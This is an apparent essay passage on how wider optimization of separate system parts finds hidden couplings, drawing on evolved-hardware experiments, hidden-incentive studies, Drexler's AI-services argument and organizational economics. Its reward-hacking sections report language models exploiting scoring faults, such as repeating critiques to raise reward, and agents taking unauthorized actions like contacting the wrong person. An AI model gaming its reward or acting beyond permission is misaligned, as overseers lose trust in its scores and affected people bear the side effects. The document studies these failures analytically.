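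To work out how much more, measure each timetable's score S and its effect on the neighbour E in standard deviations from their averages. If both are normally distributed and their correlation is ρ, then

E = ρS + √(1 − ρ²) Z

where Z is variation unrelated to the score. Picking the highest S leaves the average of Z at zero, so the winner's average effect is ρ times its average score. The best of 10 draws from a normal distribution averages 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 1,000 averages 3.24, and the best of a million averages 4.86. With a correlation of 0.1, the average effect on the neighbour is therefore about 0.15, 0.32 or 0.49 standard deviations.

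If the correlation is zero, the average effect stays at zero however many timetables the part tries. With a correlation of 0.1, searching a hundred thousand times as many options only about triples the effect, because extreme scores are rare in a normal distribution. The effect of one such choice would be hard to notice, since Z alone varies by about one standard deviation. Over a hundred independent choices, each made with the widest search, the effects add up to 49 standard deviations, while the total varies randomly by only about 10.

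This example is unusually mild because its scores are normally distributed. The table adds two cases. In the heavy-tailed case, the chance that a score exceeds s is 1/s³ for any s above 1, and the effect still rises by 0.1 standard deviations for each standard deviation of score. In the last column, scores are normal except that one timetable in 100,000 gains an extra 10 standard deviations by pushing the neighbour's jobs out of memory altogether.

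| Timetables tried | Average effect, normal scores | Average effect, heavy-tailed scores | Chance that the winner pushes the neighbour out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 0.32 | 1.4 | 1% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.49 | 15 | over 99.99% |

With ten options, the normal and heavy-tailed cases are almost indistinguishable. In the last column, the correlation between pushing the neighbour out and scoring well is only about 0.03, lower than in the other two columns, yet a search of a million timetables almost always chooses one that pushes the neighbour out. A tester who examined a thousand timetables would have a one per cent chance of seeing one. When influencing the neighbour is the best way to score, a correlation measured on ordinary options poorly predicts what a wider search will choose.

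Many optimizers also build on their earlier successes, so they can reach options that a million random draws would almost never include. The search can also happen outside training. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, compares three routes to reward hacking (scoring well by exploiting faults in the scoring): updating a model's weights, selecting among its outputs, and revising its prompts. An operator who starts choosing the best of 1,000 answers instead of the best of 10 has not changed the model, so an earlier check of that part would still appear valid.

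### Thompson's circuit

*An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* (Thompson, 1996) describes a clear physical example, in which an evolutionary algorithm configured a field-programmable gate array, a chip made of small logic cells whose functions and connections software can set. The algorithm controlled a 10 by 10 corner of cells, each of which could connect only to its four immediate neighbours. A string of 1,800 bits specified the configuration.

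The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone, giving a steady 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. It had no clock, which would have made the task easy, and no components outside the chip. Each cell passes on a signal within a few nanoseconds, a delay about five orders of magnitude shorter than the tones' periods.

The algorithm began with 50 random configurations. It loaded each onto the real chip, played five half-second bursts of each tone in random order, and scored the configuration by how much the average output voltage differed between the tones. The score did not depend on how the circuit worked. The algorithm then copied the best configuration unchanged into the next generation and bred the other 49 by recombining and mutating parents, favouring high scorers. The best of the first 50 put out 5 volts whatever the input. By about generation 4,100 the output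 looked perfect, and Thompson let the run continue to generation 5,000. The full run made about 250,000 tests over two to three weeks, a tiny sample of the 2^1800 possible configurations.

To find which cells mattered, Thompson traced every wired path to the output, which eliminated about half of the circuit. A program then fixed the outputs of randomly chosen cells at constant values, one cell at a time, and left each one fixed if performance did not suffer. Only 32 cells were needed, and some of these had no wired path through which they could influence the output. Fixing one of the unconnected cells in the top left corner caused stray pulses or a short delay. Fixing another, at the bottom right, severely damaged performance. No neighbour used that cell's output, but two working connections ran through it. Thompson suggested that the cells might interact through the power-supply wiring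 or electromagnetically, but did not establish which.

The chip's wiring diagram corresponds to an interface, and an engineer who relied on it would have dismissed those cells as irrelevant. Testing cells one at a time also missed some effects, because fixing any one of several cells in the top left corner reduced performance too little for the program to detect, but fixing them all had a noticeable effect. Thompson had to watch an oscilloscope for several minutes at a time to catch the occasional errors.

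The circuit also depended on its temperature and its position on the chip. It worked perfectly across the range of about 10°C in which it had evolved, but began to make errors at 43.0°C and at 23.5°C. When Thompson moved the final population to another region of the same chip, the score of the previous best configuration fell by about 7 per cent. Another member of the population came within 0.1 per cent of perfect there, and a hundred more generations restored perfect performance.

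Thompson points out that human designers usually break a circuit into parts they can understand separately and restrict how those parts interact. The evolutionary algorithm had no such restriction. The experiment is strong evidence that search can use unlisted channels between components. It is weaker evidence about AI parts with separate scores, because the algorithm configured all hundred cells together for one shared score and no cell ran its own search.

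### The evolved radio

In another experiment, the search used equipment outside the circuit. *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes an attempt to evolve a 25 kHz oscillator, a circuit whose signal repeats 25,000 times a second. The algorithm had ten transistors and a board of programmable switches for connecting them, but no capacitors, which normally provide the timing.

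Oscillation is very unlikely to arise by chance in a network of transistors, so the score also rewarded a strong output, even if it was only noise. The experimenters anticipated one false signal, the 50 Hz hum of the British mains supply, and excluded it by giving credit for frequency only above 60 Hz. Ten of the 20 runs produced real oscillators within 1 per cent of the target.

Some other circuits scored well without oscillating stably. Bird and Layzell concluded that these circuits were amplifying radio signals from nearby computers, and that the signals were steady enough over the two-millisecond measurement to score well. The tracks of the printed circuit board acted as an aerial, connected to a nominally open switch. When someone put a hand near one of these circuits, its output voltage rose.

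Layzell had found other hidden dependencies. Some earlier circuits worked only while an oscilloscope was attached, because current flowed to ground through it. Some of the evolved oscillators stopped when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench. Replacing the transistors in a typical oscillator with nominally identical ones changed its frequency by up to 30 per cent. A simulation failed to oscillate even though it included all the stray capacitance the experimenters expected, so a detailed list of known effects had still left out something that mattered.

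These results also appear on modern chips. Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021), in *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*, loaded a hand-designed oscillator onto four modern chips of the same model and measured frequencies between 9.37 and 9.91 MHz, a spread of about 6 per cent. They then loaded an oscillator that had evolved on one chip onto three others. It produced no output on two of them and ran at a completely different frequency on the third. Wide searches have also become easier to run. *Evolving Hardware by Direct Bitstream Manipulation of a Modern FPGA* (2022) reports a successful modern repeat of Thompson's tone experiment that tested configurations over 130 times faster than previous approaches.

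As a remedy, Thompson proposed scoring each candidate on about ten chips from different batches, at different temperatures and supply voltages. Whitley and colleagues describe a later rig that he built along these lines. A circuit that relied on one chip's defects would score badly in these tests. But varied testing removes only the dependencies that vary between tests. If neighbouring cells influence each other on every chip of that model, the search can still use that influence.

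### Hidden incentives in learning systems

The same kind of selection can act on learning programs. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) studied learners that improve their scores by changing their own future inputs. For example, a news recommender can become more accurate by predicting clicks better or by making its users more predictable. They call an incentive *hidden* if a learner would not learn to act on it even with unlimited capacity and training.

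In one experiment, an agent plays a game against its own previous move. If it cooperates, it loses half a point now and gains a full point at the next step. Training counts only the current reward, so the agent should learn never to cooperate, and ordinary learners almost never cooperated.

Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training without changing the reward. This method trains many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best-scoring fifth, slightly altering the copies' settings. In large populations, the agents often learned to cooperate.

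Two mechanisms seem to account for this. The outer selection process can compare learners after several steps, when cooperation has had time to raise their scores. But agents also learned to cooperate when selection took place after every step. An agent that cooperates now probably also cooperated a moment ago, so it is already benefiting when the outer process compares scores. As in the timetable example, no learner plans ahead, but those that have improved their own inputs tend to score well. Larger populations failed more often because they were more likely to contain a cooperator with an unusually high score. Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action from experience, sometimes failed even without an outer process. In three of five runs, the agent kept cooperating 80 to 90 per cent of the time.

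Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender in which showing an article increased a user's interest in its topic and affected whether that type of user came back. Population-based training made the recommender more accurate than ordinary training did. It also changed users more, but only at accuracies above 60 per cent, and among learners with low accuracy it changed them less. A developer who tested only weak versions would have wrongly concluded that population-based training changes users less. The researchers built the influence on users into the simulation, so it can't show how large the effect is on a real news site.

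The proposed defence, *context swapping*, repeatedly moves learners between copies of the environment, so that when one learner changes its environment, another gets the benefit. This reduced the unwanted behaviour to near its ordinary level in the simple tests, though cooperation still reached 20 per cent in one setting with ten learners and selection after every step. It did not work well in the recommender simulation.

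### Reward hacking in current models

Developers of language models run into similar problems in training. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes training a model to write critiques like those of human reviewers. The developers first rewarded the model for the share of the reviewers' points that its critiques covered, and it learned to write too many critiques. They switched to a measure that also penalized superfluous points. Late in a long training run, the model began repeating identical critiques, which raised this reward while its results got worse. The developers then added a check for repetition to the instructions for comparing critiques. In each case, they identified the exploit only after the model had learned it.

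Researchers disagree about how inevitable such behaviour is. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) revisits AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small test environments from 2017, with language models as the agents. It reports that reinforcement learning did not correct the models' failures, and attributes reward hacking to capable models optimizing imperfect measures of what their designers want. *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) puts more of the blame on the training process. It argues that reward hacking arises when updates push a model off its natural learning path, in directions that raise the reward without improving the work. If that is right, developers could prevent some exploits without anticipating them.

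Side effects on the outside world are also common. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 leading models on 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets, and checked for unauthorized actions such as writing to the wrong record or contacting the wrong person. Violations occurred in 15.2 per cent of the 2,211 runs, and the rate differed by a factor of 4.7 between models that completed their tasks about equally often. Measuring only task success would miss that difference. But the rate was 38.8 per cent when the request was ambiguous and 8.4 per cent otherwise, so many of the violations may be misunderstandings rather than effects discovered by search.

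### Drexler's argument that optimization constrains

Drexler argues that stronger optimization can make an AI service safer, partly because optimizing hard for a narrow task removes abilities the task doesn't need. An efficient translation system will not be able to plan a route for a vehicle, just as a race car can't carry a busload of passengers. Off-task planning takes computing power, so an optimizer that has to economize on computing will eliminate it.

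The argument explicitly requires an objective limited in space, time and scope, so that distant and long-term effects add nothing to the system's score. The score must also penalize resource use and unintended effects on people. With those penalties, Drexler expects stronger optimization to actively reduce unwanted effects.

The timetable example supports this reasoning. Let the developers subtract λ points from the score for each standard deviation of delay to the neighbour, with the correlation between score and delay still at 0.1. The table shows the average delay when the part picks the best of a million timetables under the new score:

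| Charge λ | Average delay to the neighbour |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.49 |
| 0.05 | 0.24 |
| 0.1 | 0 |
| 0.2 | −0.49 |

When the penalty for delaying the neighbour is 0.2, the widest search makes the neighbour wait less than a random timetable would, and a narrower search gives a smaller improvement. So more optimization helps the neighbour if the penalty outweighs what the part gains by causing the delay, and harms it otherwise. For the rare timetable, the penalty for pushing the neighbour out would have to cancel a gain of 10 standard deviations, and the developers would have to know to impose it.

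### Whether the conditions hold

The condition about costs is plausible for elaborate off-task planning. Drexler points out that a charge for computing can prevent risks nobody has thought of, because it applies whatever the computing is for. The charge works less well for a foundation model, because reusing the model with all its abilities may be cheaper than building a smaller one for each job.

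Penalizing a part for the resources it uses itself can also make coupling worse. Suppose a part can do a job alone, scoring 100 and using 10 units of computing, or score 98 with 1 unit by leaving a neighbour to do the other 9 units of work. Without a penalty, it does the job alone. A penalty of half a point per unit lowers that score to 95 but the offloading score only to 97.5, so the part offloads. If the developers also penalize it for the neighbour's 9 units, offloading scores 93, and the part goes back to doing the job alone. Thompson's circuit needed very few cells partly because it used physical effects that conventional designers avoid. Penalizing cell use would have made those effects even more valuable.

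Drexler writes that a service may perform unknown tasks, but not ones that are "both costly and irrelevant to external objectives". This argument does not rule out unknown tasks that use few resources or raise the score. The radio circuits picked up a signal that other machines were already producing, and this raised their score, so a penalty on computing would not have removed the behaviour.

Limits in time and scope must also apply to every process that selects the part. Drexler says optimizing a system for a bounded task is itself a bounded task. In the cooperation game, each learner's objective covered only the current step, but the outer selection still favoured learners that improved their later inputs. A development service could likewise score each version of a part on one day's work but choose which versions to keep based on a month of results. It could then select for side effects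 that take weeks to improve those results, even though no version's objective extends beyond a day.

The hardest condition to meet is that developers can list the unintended effects and decide how much to reward or penalize each one. Krueger and colleagues say that assigning suitable rewards to every strategy and side effect is intractable in real-world settings. Listing the effects can go wrong even in a laboratory with ten transistors. In Layzell's experiment, the experimenters excluded mains hum, but the search found radio signals. People who work to targets also find such gaps, as do compilers that exploit loose specifications.

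Developers can avoid listing every route by penalizing the part for its effect on the neighbour. They could measure how long the neighbour waits with and without the part running, and penalize the difference whether it came through memory, timing or the power supply. In the normal case with a correlation of 0.1, an average effect of 0.49 standard deviations would be distinguishable from noise after about 17 independent choices, while an effect of 0.15 would take about 170. Wider searches can produce larger side effects, which are easier to detect if developers measure the right quantities. Developers must still choose those quantities and separate unwanted influence from the influence the part is supposed to have. Once the measurement becomes part of the score, the search may also find options that affect the measurement more than they affect the neighbour.

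Drexler suggests using models that predict human approval to flag concerns and constrain other systems. Such a model could score effects that no engineer had written down, which is an advantage over a fixed list. But a strong optimizer could exploit that learned score. Krueger and colleagues add that a system trained on human feedback might improve its score by changing people's preferences so that they are easier to satisfy.

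An optimizer can sometimes help developers list effects that the interface omits. In *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, Biddulph and Carroll (2026) improved models' scores in environments with exploitable rewards by revising the models' written instructions instead of their weights. The revised instructions described the exploits in plain language, and deleting those descriptions improved the models' behavior while keeping the legitimate gains. Developers can use this method in practice to identify some effects they failed to anticipate, but only those that the search has already found and that written instructions can express.

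Drexler expects developers to learn which combinations of components produce unwanted emergent behaviour, and to avoid them. That hope is reasonable when the first failure is visible and harmless. But the radio circuits scored well, and it took an oscilloscope to show that they weren't oscillating properly.

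## What firms show about divided work and strong incentives

Managers who divide work between departments have the same problem as developers who penalize side effects, because both have to know which effects matter. A firm is a system whose parts are departments, each with its own task, and managers decide what passes between them. Managers can also change how hard a department pursues its own target, mostly through pay. Firms therefore provide evidence about how well the people who divide up a system know its real dependencies, and about what happens to the whole when the parts try harder.

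### Departments and technical dependencies

In 1968 the programmer Melvin Conway argued that organizations produce designs that copy their communication structures. Management scholars call the general idea the *mirroring hypothesis*. It predicts that people will have ties where their tasks depend on each other, and few ties elsewhere. *The mirroring hypothesis* (Colfer and Baldwin, 2016) reviewed 142 studies that compared the ties between people with the dependencies between their tasks.

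Colfer and Baldwin define mirroring with two matrices. One records which tasks may need to change when another task changes. The other records who does each task and which people have a tie, such as regular communication, a shared workplace or a common employer. Suppose Alice, Bob and Carol each have one task, and the only dependency is that Bob's task depends on Alice's. The system is mirrored if Alice and Bob have a tie and Carol has none. Colfer and Baldwin argue that this arrangement saves scarce attention, because it puts communication where technical problems are most likely.

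Of the 142 studies, 68 simply asked whether ties and dependencies matched:

| Setting | Studies | Mirrored | Partly mirrored | Not mirrored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole industries | 7 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Within one firm | 16 | 12 | 3 | 1 |
| Buyers and suppliers | 17 | 13 | 1 | 3 |
| Management of knowledge | 6 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Alliances and consortia | 4 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Open collaborative projects | 18 | 5 | 3 | 10 |

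Mirroring is common in firms but not in open collaborative projects, most of which produce software. Colfer and Baldwin attribute the difference to digital tools, which let each contributor see and change the current state of the work. Strangers can therefore form a group for a few days or coordinate without talking. AI agents that share files and a message board resemble these projects more than they resemble departments, so mirroring is weakest in the setting most like theirs.

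Mirroring also does not imply weak coupling. Alice and Bob have a tie because one's work affects the other's. A firm in which every task depends on every other would be perfectly mirrored if everybody talked to everybody. Researchers can also compare ties only with dependencies that somebody has already found.

The other 74 studies looked at performance, and 64 of them concerned firms. Mirrored organizations did well in 21 studies and badly in 6, unmirrored ones did well in 13 and badly in 10, and partly mirrored ones did well in 20 and badly in none. Colfer and Baldwin attribute this last result to scholars' habit of studying successful firms. The counts therefore don't reliably show how often each arrangement succeeds, but the reasons for failure are informative.

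All ten unmirrored failures had the same cause, which Colfer and Baldwin call *premature modularization*. Managers divided the organization to match a supposedly modular product before anyone knew how its components depended on each other. When unexpected dependencies turned up, staff dealt with them ad hoc and performance suffered. In the car industry, Ford moved quickly to hand the design and testing of whole modules to suppliers, and failed. Hyundai went more slowly and appeared to be succeeding.

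A smaller case shows that even a written interface can fail. Chrysler outsourced the windshield wipers for the Jeep Cherokee with explicit specifications. The supplier misunderstood some of them, the design failed, and the two firms started over. On the second attempt, their engineers held face-to-face meetings and spoke by phone every day, and the design worked.

The partly mirrored firms suggest a remedy. Their knowledge extended beyond the work they did themselves. A company that assembles aircraft from other firms' components, for example, may employ engineers who understand components it doesn't make. This costs more than strict mirroring, but it helps the company notice dependencies that the current division of work leaves out. Drexler's proposal to limit the information that crosses between AI services is compatible with this remedy if the limits apply to the services and not to whoever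 oversees them.

### Missed connections in chip-making equipment

People can also misjudge the dependencies in a product they have made for years. Henderson and Clark (1990), in *Architectural Innovation*, studied the makers of photolithographic aligners, machines that shine light through a patterned mask to print circuits on a silicon wafer. They collected data on sales and research spending for every product-development project from 1962 to 1986, and interviewed more than a hundred people. They call an innovation *architectural* if it changes how a product's components fit together but not the basic idea behind each component.

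The industry went through four architectural innovations, and each time a new entrant took the lead. The table gives shares of all sales of each generation up to 1986:

| Generation | Leading firm | A leader from the generation before |
|---|---|---|
| Contact aligner | Cobilt, 44% | – |
| Proximity aligner | Canon, 67% | Kasper, 8% |
| Scanning projection aligner | Perkin-Elmer, 78% | Canon, 21% |
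| First-generation stepper | GCA, 55% | Perkin-Elmer, 10% |
| Second-generation stepper | Nikon, 70% | GCA, 12% |

Complacency doesn't explain this well, because in nearly every case the established firm invested heavily in the new generation.

The clearest example is Kasper Instruments, which in 1973 supplied about half the market for contact aligners, in which the mask touches the wafer during exposure. Contact can damage the mask, so a proximity aligner holds it a small distance from the wafer. Both machines have a mechanism that sets the gap. A contact aligner uses it only to separate the mask and wafer while the operator lines them up, so its accuracy hardly matters. In a proximity aligner, the mechanism must keep the mask at exactly the right height and parallel to the wafer throughout the exposure. Its accuracy then depends as much on how it connects to the rest of the machine as on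 its own design.

Kasper's engineers slightly modified the old mechanism and put the new aligner on sale. When customers complained about accuracy, the engineers blamed errors in how customers processed the wafers, because such errors had caused most of the trouble with contact aligners. They then judged Canon's rival machine by the criteria they had developed for their own and called it "merely a copy". They overlooked its redesigned gap mechanism because they didn't think that feature was important. Kasper left the industry in 1981.

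Kasper's gap-setting mechanism was adequate for a contact aligner. The mechanism barely changed in the new machine, but the rest of the system depended on it much more. A check of the part alone, carried over from the old machine, could not reveal that stronger dependence. Something similar happened when a carmaker's engineers used their usual methods to design a hood in a lighter, stronger steel. In testing, the hood vibrated with the engine. The methods had always worked with ordinary steel, although nobody knew quite why.

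GCA's problem is closer to the design of AI systems. Its engineers worked in groups organized by component, and communication between the groups followed the structure of the first-generation stepper. Nikon's advantage came from how the optical system fitted into the rest of the machine. GCA's engineers could push each component to its limits, but few of them were responsible for understanding interactions, and they found it very hard to work out what Nikon had done.

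These histories have other possible explanations. Kasper also had rapid changes of top management and trouble running a high-volume factory. Henderson and Clark also chose the industry partly because it offered several examples of their idea. In a later statistical analysis of field-study data from the same industry, Henderson (1993) found that established firms trying to exploit what she called radical innovations did significantly less productive research than new entrants. This supports the view that experience handicapped the established firms, but it doesn't show that missed dependencies were the reason.

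### Dividing a problem too finely

Case studies can't show what would have happened under a different division of work, but simulations can. *Modularity and Innovation in Complex Systems* (Ethiraj and Levinthal, 2004) models a firm that makes 30 yes-or-no decisions, grouped into five true modules of six, with many links inside each module and very few between modules. Each decision contributes a random amount between 0 and 1, which depends on its own setting and the settings of the decisions that affect it. The firm's performance is the average contribution, so a random starting design scores about 0.5.

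The firm's designers don't know the true modules. They split the 30 decisions into between one and thirty departments of equal size. In each period, all the departments move at once. Each picks one of its decisions at random and reverses it if this would raise the department's own average, taking everything else as fixed. Ethiraj and Levinthal ran each arrangement 100 times.

After 100 periods, firms with the correct five departments averaged 0.680. Firms with a single department had reached only 0.663 because they tried just one change per period, but by period 1,000 they had reached 0.685. Firms with thirty departments fluctuated between 0.565 and 0.575 and had improved little since period 10. In this model, too little division mostly slows improvement, whereas extreme division permanently prevents most of it.

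The cycling can arise with just two departments that make one decision each. Suppose each department contributes 0.9 when the two decisions match and 0.1 when they differ. If the decisions start at 0 and 1, each department sees that it would gain by switching if the other didn't, so both switch. The decisions are then 1 and 0, which still differ, and the departments can repeat this forever even though they want the same outcome. A single department in charge of both decisions would change one of them and stop.

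Taking turns would solve the problem for this pair. But Ethiraj and Levinthal report qualitatively similar results when only one department moved at a time, so simultaneous moves can't be the whole explanation. A department that ignores its links to other departments will also accept changes that raise its own average but lower the other departments' averages by more.

Moderate mistakes in the number of departments did little harm. Firms with three or six performed about as well as firms with five, so designers don't have to find the exact boundaries. In runs where firms only copied whole modules from each other, having too many departments did less damage than having too few. When firms also adjusted the modules themselves, having too many again did more damage than having too few. A developer who only swaps finished components is closer to the copying case, and one who keeps tuning each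 component is closer to the runs where firms made their own changes.

Ethiraj and Levinthal's real-world example is Intel's Itanium chip. As many as 500 people worked on it, in separate groups that were each responsible for one piece. When the architects first fitted the pieces together in 1996, the chip was far too big to manufacture economically. Later, engineers made slight design changes to speed up the slowest signals, and many of these changes disrupted the timing of signals elsewhere. A change to one module could create work for several hundred other people.

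Marengo and Dosi (2005) described a related trade-off in another model of divided problem-solving. Nearly decomposable structures tend to reach good solutions faster. But when the elements of a problem depend heavily on each other, a decentralized organization is very unlikely ever to generate the best solution, and selection can't pick a solution that was never generated.

### Why a firm might want its departments to interfere

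Rivkin and Siggelkow (2006), in *Organizing to Strategize in the Face of Interactions*, found that interference between departments can be useful as well as harmful. They simulated firms that each face eight yes-or-no decisions, and compared different structures on 1,000 randomly generated problems over 200 periods.

One experiment compared two kinds of firm, each making eight decisions that all affected one another. In the integrated firm, one department made all eight and accepted only changes that helped the whole firm. The decentralized firm had two departments, and each accepted any change that helped itself. The decentralized firm did worse at first, because its departments kept undoing each other's work, but it did better in the long run. The integrated firm tended to get stuck with a mediocre design that no single change could improve. In the decentralized firm, a change that one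 department made for its own benefit often forced the other to move away from such a design.

A third firm did best by starting with two departments and merging them after 50 periods. Early interference between the departments led it to explore widely, and the merger then let it settle. A firm that stays decentralized may never settle. Its departments can also refuse to make changes that would help the whole firm but bring them no gain.

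The benefit disappeared when the decisions didn't affect each other, because every structure then found the best design. It also disappeared for firms that started close to the best design, because wide exploration took them further from it. Interference therefore helps most when a system needs major changes, which is also when its developers have the least experience of how it behaves.

Another experiment used a perfectly decomposable problem, with two groups of four decisions and no links between the groups. Firms did better when each department controlled two decisions from each group than under the obvious structure of one department per group, provided that a chief executive reviewed the departments' proposals and chose the combination best for the whole firm. Firms with the same overlap but no chief executive did worst of all. Rivkin and Siggelkow compare the successful arrangement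 to Toyota, where functional departments overlap and senior engineers coordinate them.

This result counts against the hope that developers will keep parts separate because separation works better. A firm could perform better by blurring the boundaries between its parts, even when clean boundaries were available. The overlap helped only because somebody judged every change by its effect on the whole firm, which is the work that part-level checks are supposed to save.

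### When departments search more widely

A chief executive can end up with worse choices when departments search harder. Siggelkow and Rivkin (2006), in *When exploration backfires*, found that more exploration by low-level managers can reduce exploration by the whole firm. More exploration by these managers also lowers performance in settings that require broad search.

The rules of the eight-decision model suggest how a manager who examines more options can keep the firm from improving. Each period, a department manager examines some single changes to the department's four decisions, ranks them along with the current arrangement by departmental performance, and sends the top two options to the chief executive, who can accept a proposal or keep things as they are. A manager who examines only one change has two options, that change and the current arrangement, and sends both. A manager who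 examines all four changes has five options and holds back three. If the top two would hurt the other department, the chief executive turns them down, and the manager proposes the same two next period unless something else changes. A manager who examined one random change at a time would eventually send an option that was mediocre for the department but good for the firm.

An operator who asks an AI part for its two best plans out of a thousand is in much the same position as this chief executive. The part's score has already filtered out most of the plans, including some the operator would have preferred. Asking for a varied sample, or for some lower-scoring plans, would reduce the problem. Siggelkow and Rivkin similarly concluded in *Speed and search* that giving low-level managers plenty of processing power could slow a firm's improvement and narrow its search.

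Another possible remedy is to reward every department for the performance of the whole firm. *Balancing Search and Stability*, Rivkin and Siggelkow's 2003 simulation, varied whether managers received departmental or firm-wide rewards. It found limits to the common assumption that firm-wide rewards and capable subordinates make oversight from the top less valuable. The two departments that kept switching past each other illustrate one limit, because they already share a goal but neither knows what the other is about to do.

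All these simulations treat the links between decisions as fixed. The departments can respond to those links or ignore them, but they can't find new ones, whereas the search that produced Thompson's circuit did. The models may therefore underestimate how much a wide search affects a divided system.

### Strong incentives and unmeasured work

Pay is the most direct way to make a part of a firm optimize harder. In a 1991 paper on multitask incentives, the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom explained why paying more for one task can harm another. An employee with several tasks and limited effort will shift effort towards the task that pays. If the employer can measure only some of the tasks, a larger bonus improves those and takes effort away from the rest.

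For example, suppose an employee puts effort s into selling and effort h into helping another department. Without any bonus, each unit of either effort is worth 6 to the employee, out of professional pride or a wish to stay on good terms. The strain of the work costs s²/2 + h²/2 + sh/2. The last term means that more selling makes helping more tiring. If the firm adds a bonus of b for each unit of selling effort, the employee does best by choosing s = 4 + 4b/3 and h = 4 − 2b/3:

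| Bonus b | Selling effort | Helping effort |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 8 | 2 |
| 6 | 12 | 0 |

With the bonus, the employee puts three times as much effort into selling and stops helping the other department, although the contract has no terms about helping and the employee doesn't dislike the other department. A manager who looked only at sales would see steady improvement.

Holmström and Milgrom concluded that if an important task is hard to measure, an employer may do best to offer weak incentives for everything, or even a fixed wage. They also suggested dividing jobs by how easy the tasks are to measure, so that one employee does the measurable work for strong incentives and another does the rest for weak ones. Dividing jobs this way can conflict with near decomposability. For example, writing code and making sure others can maintain it are closely connected tasks, but this division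 would separate them because the first is much easier to score.

The argument depends on effort being limited, so it applies to AI parts only when something similar is scarce, such as running time or the capacity of a small model. A part with plenty of computing power might sell more without helping less. The selection effects in the timetable example do not depend on such scarcity.

### Two divisions and an internal price

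Strong incentives can do damage even if the designers have listed every connection between the parts. Suppose an integrated firm makes a product for 20 per unit and can sell Q units at a price of P = 100 − Q. Its profit is (80 − Q)Q, which is highest at Q = 40, where it charges 60 and earns 1,600.

The firm could instead split into a manufacturing division and a sales division, each of which maximizes its own profit. Manufacturing sets an internal price t, and sales then decides how many units to buy. Sales earns (100 − Q − t)Q, so it buys Q = (100 − t)/2. Manufacturing knows this and earns (t − 20)(100 − t)/2, which is highest at t = 60. Sales therefore buys 20 units and charges customers 80. Manufacturing earns 800 and sales earns 400, for a total of 1,200. The firm loses a quarter of its profit, and customers pay a higher price.

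The size of the loss depends on how hard manufacturing pushes. If it followed a simple rule and added ten per cent to its costs, the firm would lose almost nothing:

| Internal price | Units sold | Manufacturing profit | Sales profit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 40 | 0 | 1,600 | 1,600 |
| 22 | 39 | 78 | 1,521 | 1,599 |
| 40 | 30 | 600 | 900 | 1,500 |
| 60 | 20 | 800 | 400 | 1,200 |

The total loss is (t − 20)²/4, so it rises with the square of manufacturing's markup. A firm that tested this arrangement with an unambitious manufacturing manager would lose 1 out of 1,600 and might reasonably conclude that the divisions were safe to separate. If a more ambitious manager took over with the same contract and product, the firm would lose 400.

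The firm sells less and earns less as it adds divisions. If three divisions in a row each set the price that is most profitable for themselves, the firm sells 10 units and earns 700. With four, it sells 5 and earns 375, though in both cases each division passes any test of whether it runs its own business well.

The firm can fix this without weakening anyone's incentives by setting the internal price at 20 and having sales pay manufacturing a flat fee of 800. Sales then buys 40 units, the total returns to 1,600, and each division earns 800. The fee is the same however many units sales buys, so the interface no longer gives sales a reason to buy too few. But top management has to know that the unit cost is 20. If manufacturing reports the cost and keeps any difference between the reported and actual figures, it can report 60, and the firm is back to selling 20 units. So a better interface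 can make strong optimizers safe to combine, provided that they don't supply the figures it depends on.

Real firms may accept some conflict of this kind. *Organizing for Synergies*, by Dessein, Garicano and Gertner, models companies that combine business units with company-wide functions such as purchasing. These companies choose to create an incentive conflict in which functional managers want too much standardization and business-unit managers want too much local adaptation. Some distortion can therefore be part of a sensible design, although lost profit is easier to accept in a firm than harm is in a safety case.

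### What happens when firms raise the stakes

The best field evidence on strong incentives comes from pay schemes whose rewards vary. In *The Cost of High-Powered Incentives* (2014), the economist Ian Larkin studied salespeople at a large business software vendor. Their commission rate rose with their sales in a quarter, so they could earn more by bunching deals into the same quarter.

Suppose a salesperson earns 5 per cent commission on the first $1 million of sales in a quarter and 10 per cent on anything above it. Two $1 million deals closed in separate quarters earn $100,000 in commission. If the salesperson offers the second customer a 20 per cent discount to sign in the same quarter as the first, the commission rises to $130,000, but the vendor loses $200,000 in revenue.

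Larkin found that salespeople agreed to significantly lower prices in quarters when they had a financial reason to close a deal. He estimated that this mispricing cost the vendor 6 to 8 per cent of revenue. The comparison between quarters is useful because the firm and its products stay the same while the reward for closing a deal changes. The vendor had tied pay to quarterly sales, and its staff found that they could raise those sales by adjusting prices and closing dates.

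Strong incentives don't always have this effect. Edward Lazear's *Performance Pay and Productivity* (2000) studied Safelite Glass, a windshield replacement company, as it switched its installers from hourly wages to pay per windshield. Output per worker rose by 44 per cent, and about half of the gain came from the same people producing more. One installer's work barely affects another's, and Safelite made installers redo faulty work on their own time, so they bore the most obvious side effect of rushing. These are close to the conditions under which Drexler expects stronger optimization to be safe.

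Competition between units can help too. According to *Regulating Organizational Search*, more than a quarter of Fortune 500 companies have evaluated business units and managers by comparing them with one another. In the paper's simulation, these comparisons improved the whole firm's performance in some circumstances.

Larkin and Lazear examined real changes in the strength of incentives, but neither measured whether those changes made one department more sensitive to another. The mirroring studies and the history of photolithography show that experienced people overlook dependencies, but they don't compare weak incentives with strong ones. The claim that harder optimization raises the coupling between departments is based mainly on models and on calculations like the one about internal prices.

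### How far people resemble AI parts

Some failures in firms happen because people have limited attention, and AI parts may have more of it. Kasper's engineers relied on old assumptions because nobody can reconsider every connection in a machine each time a customer complains. A language model could read every complaint and design document, and might notice the pattern sooner. But having more attention available also weakens both Colfer and Baldwin's explanation for mirroring and Simon's reason for expecting sparse links.

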